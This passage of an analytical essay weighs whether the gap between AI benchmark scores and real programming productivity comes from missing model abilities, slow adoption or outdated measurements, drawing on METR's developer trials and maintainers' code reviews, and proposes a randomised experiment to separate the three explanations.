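The clearest sign that models lack an ability comes from METR's November 2026 update, which included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Old models or slow managers can't explain those failures. But designing AI tests is a rare job, and METR's staff may judge it especially strictly.

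The rejected code also seems to reflect a missing ability, at least in the models of 2024 and 2025, but the gap doesn't look permanent. When METR compared successive models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the tests didn't measure.

Slow adoption is consistent with the transcripts, in which seven colleagues using the same tool had savings that ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. In METR's survey, people with more experience of AI tools also reported larger gains. This could be because practice helps, or because people who gain a lot keep using the tools. The first trial offers some evidence against the practice explanation, since developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and those who already knew it were slowed about as much as the rest. But that trial used tools from early 2025, and its results may not apply to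 learning to manage several agents.

The success of AI companies doesn't settle the question either. They adopted AI early, but they also do an unusual amount of programming, which is the work developers have most heavily trained models to do. A hospital that adopted AI just as early might gain much less.

The explanation that the measurements are outdated has the most direct support. Among developers who returned for METR's second trial, the estimated effect of AI changed from a slowdown to a speed-up within about a year, despite a bias in the opposite direction. The intervals overlap, so chance may account for part of the change. The maintainers' review covers models only up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't show whether they would still reject half of the solutions that pass the benchmark. Keeping measurements current is likely to get harder, because fewer people will agree to work without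 AI as it becomes more useful.

For programming, old measurements probably explain a good part of the gap, but they can't explain all of it, given how current models did on METR's judgement tasks. These studies provide the least evidence about slow adoption, since none of them compares similar firms that use the same model in different ways.

An experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would give the same model to many similar teams, choose half at random for training and help with reorganising their work, and count the finished work that customers or colleagues accept. A year later they would replace the model and measure again. If the teams with help did better than the others before the model changed, adoption would be the obstacle. If all the teams improved when the new model arrived, earlier studies were out of date. Any kind of work that neither change improved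 would be a good place to look for an ability the models lack. The teams would have to use an ageing model for a year, and METR's experience suggests many would refuse.
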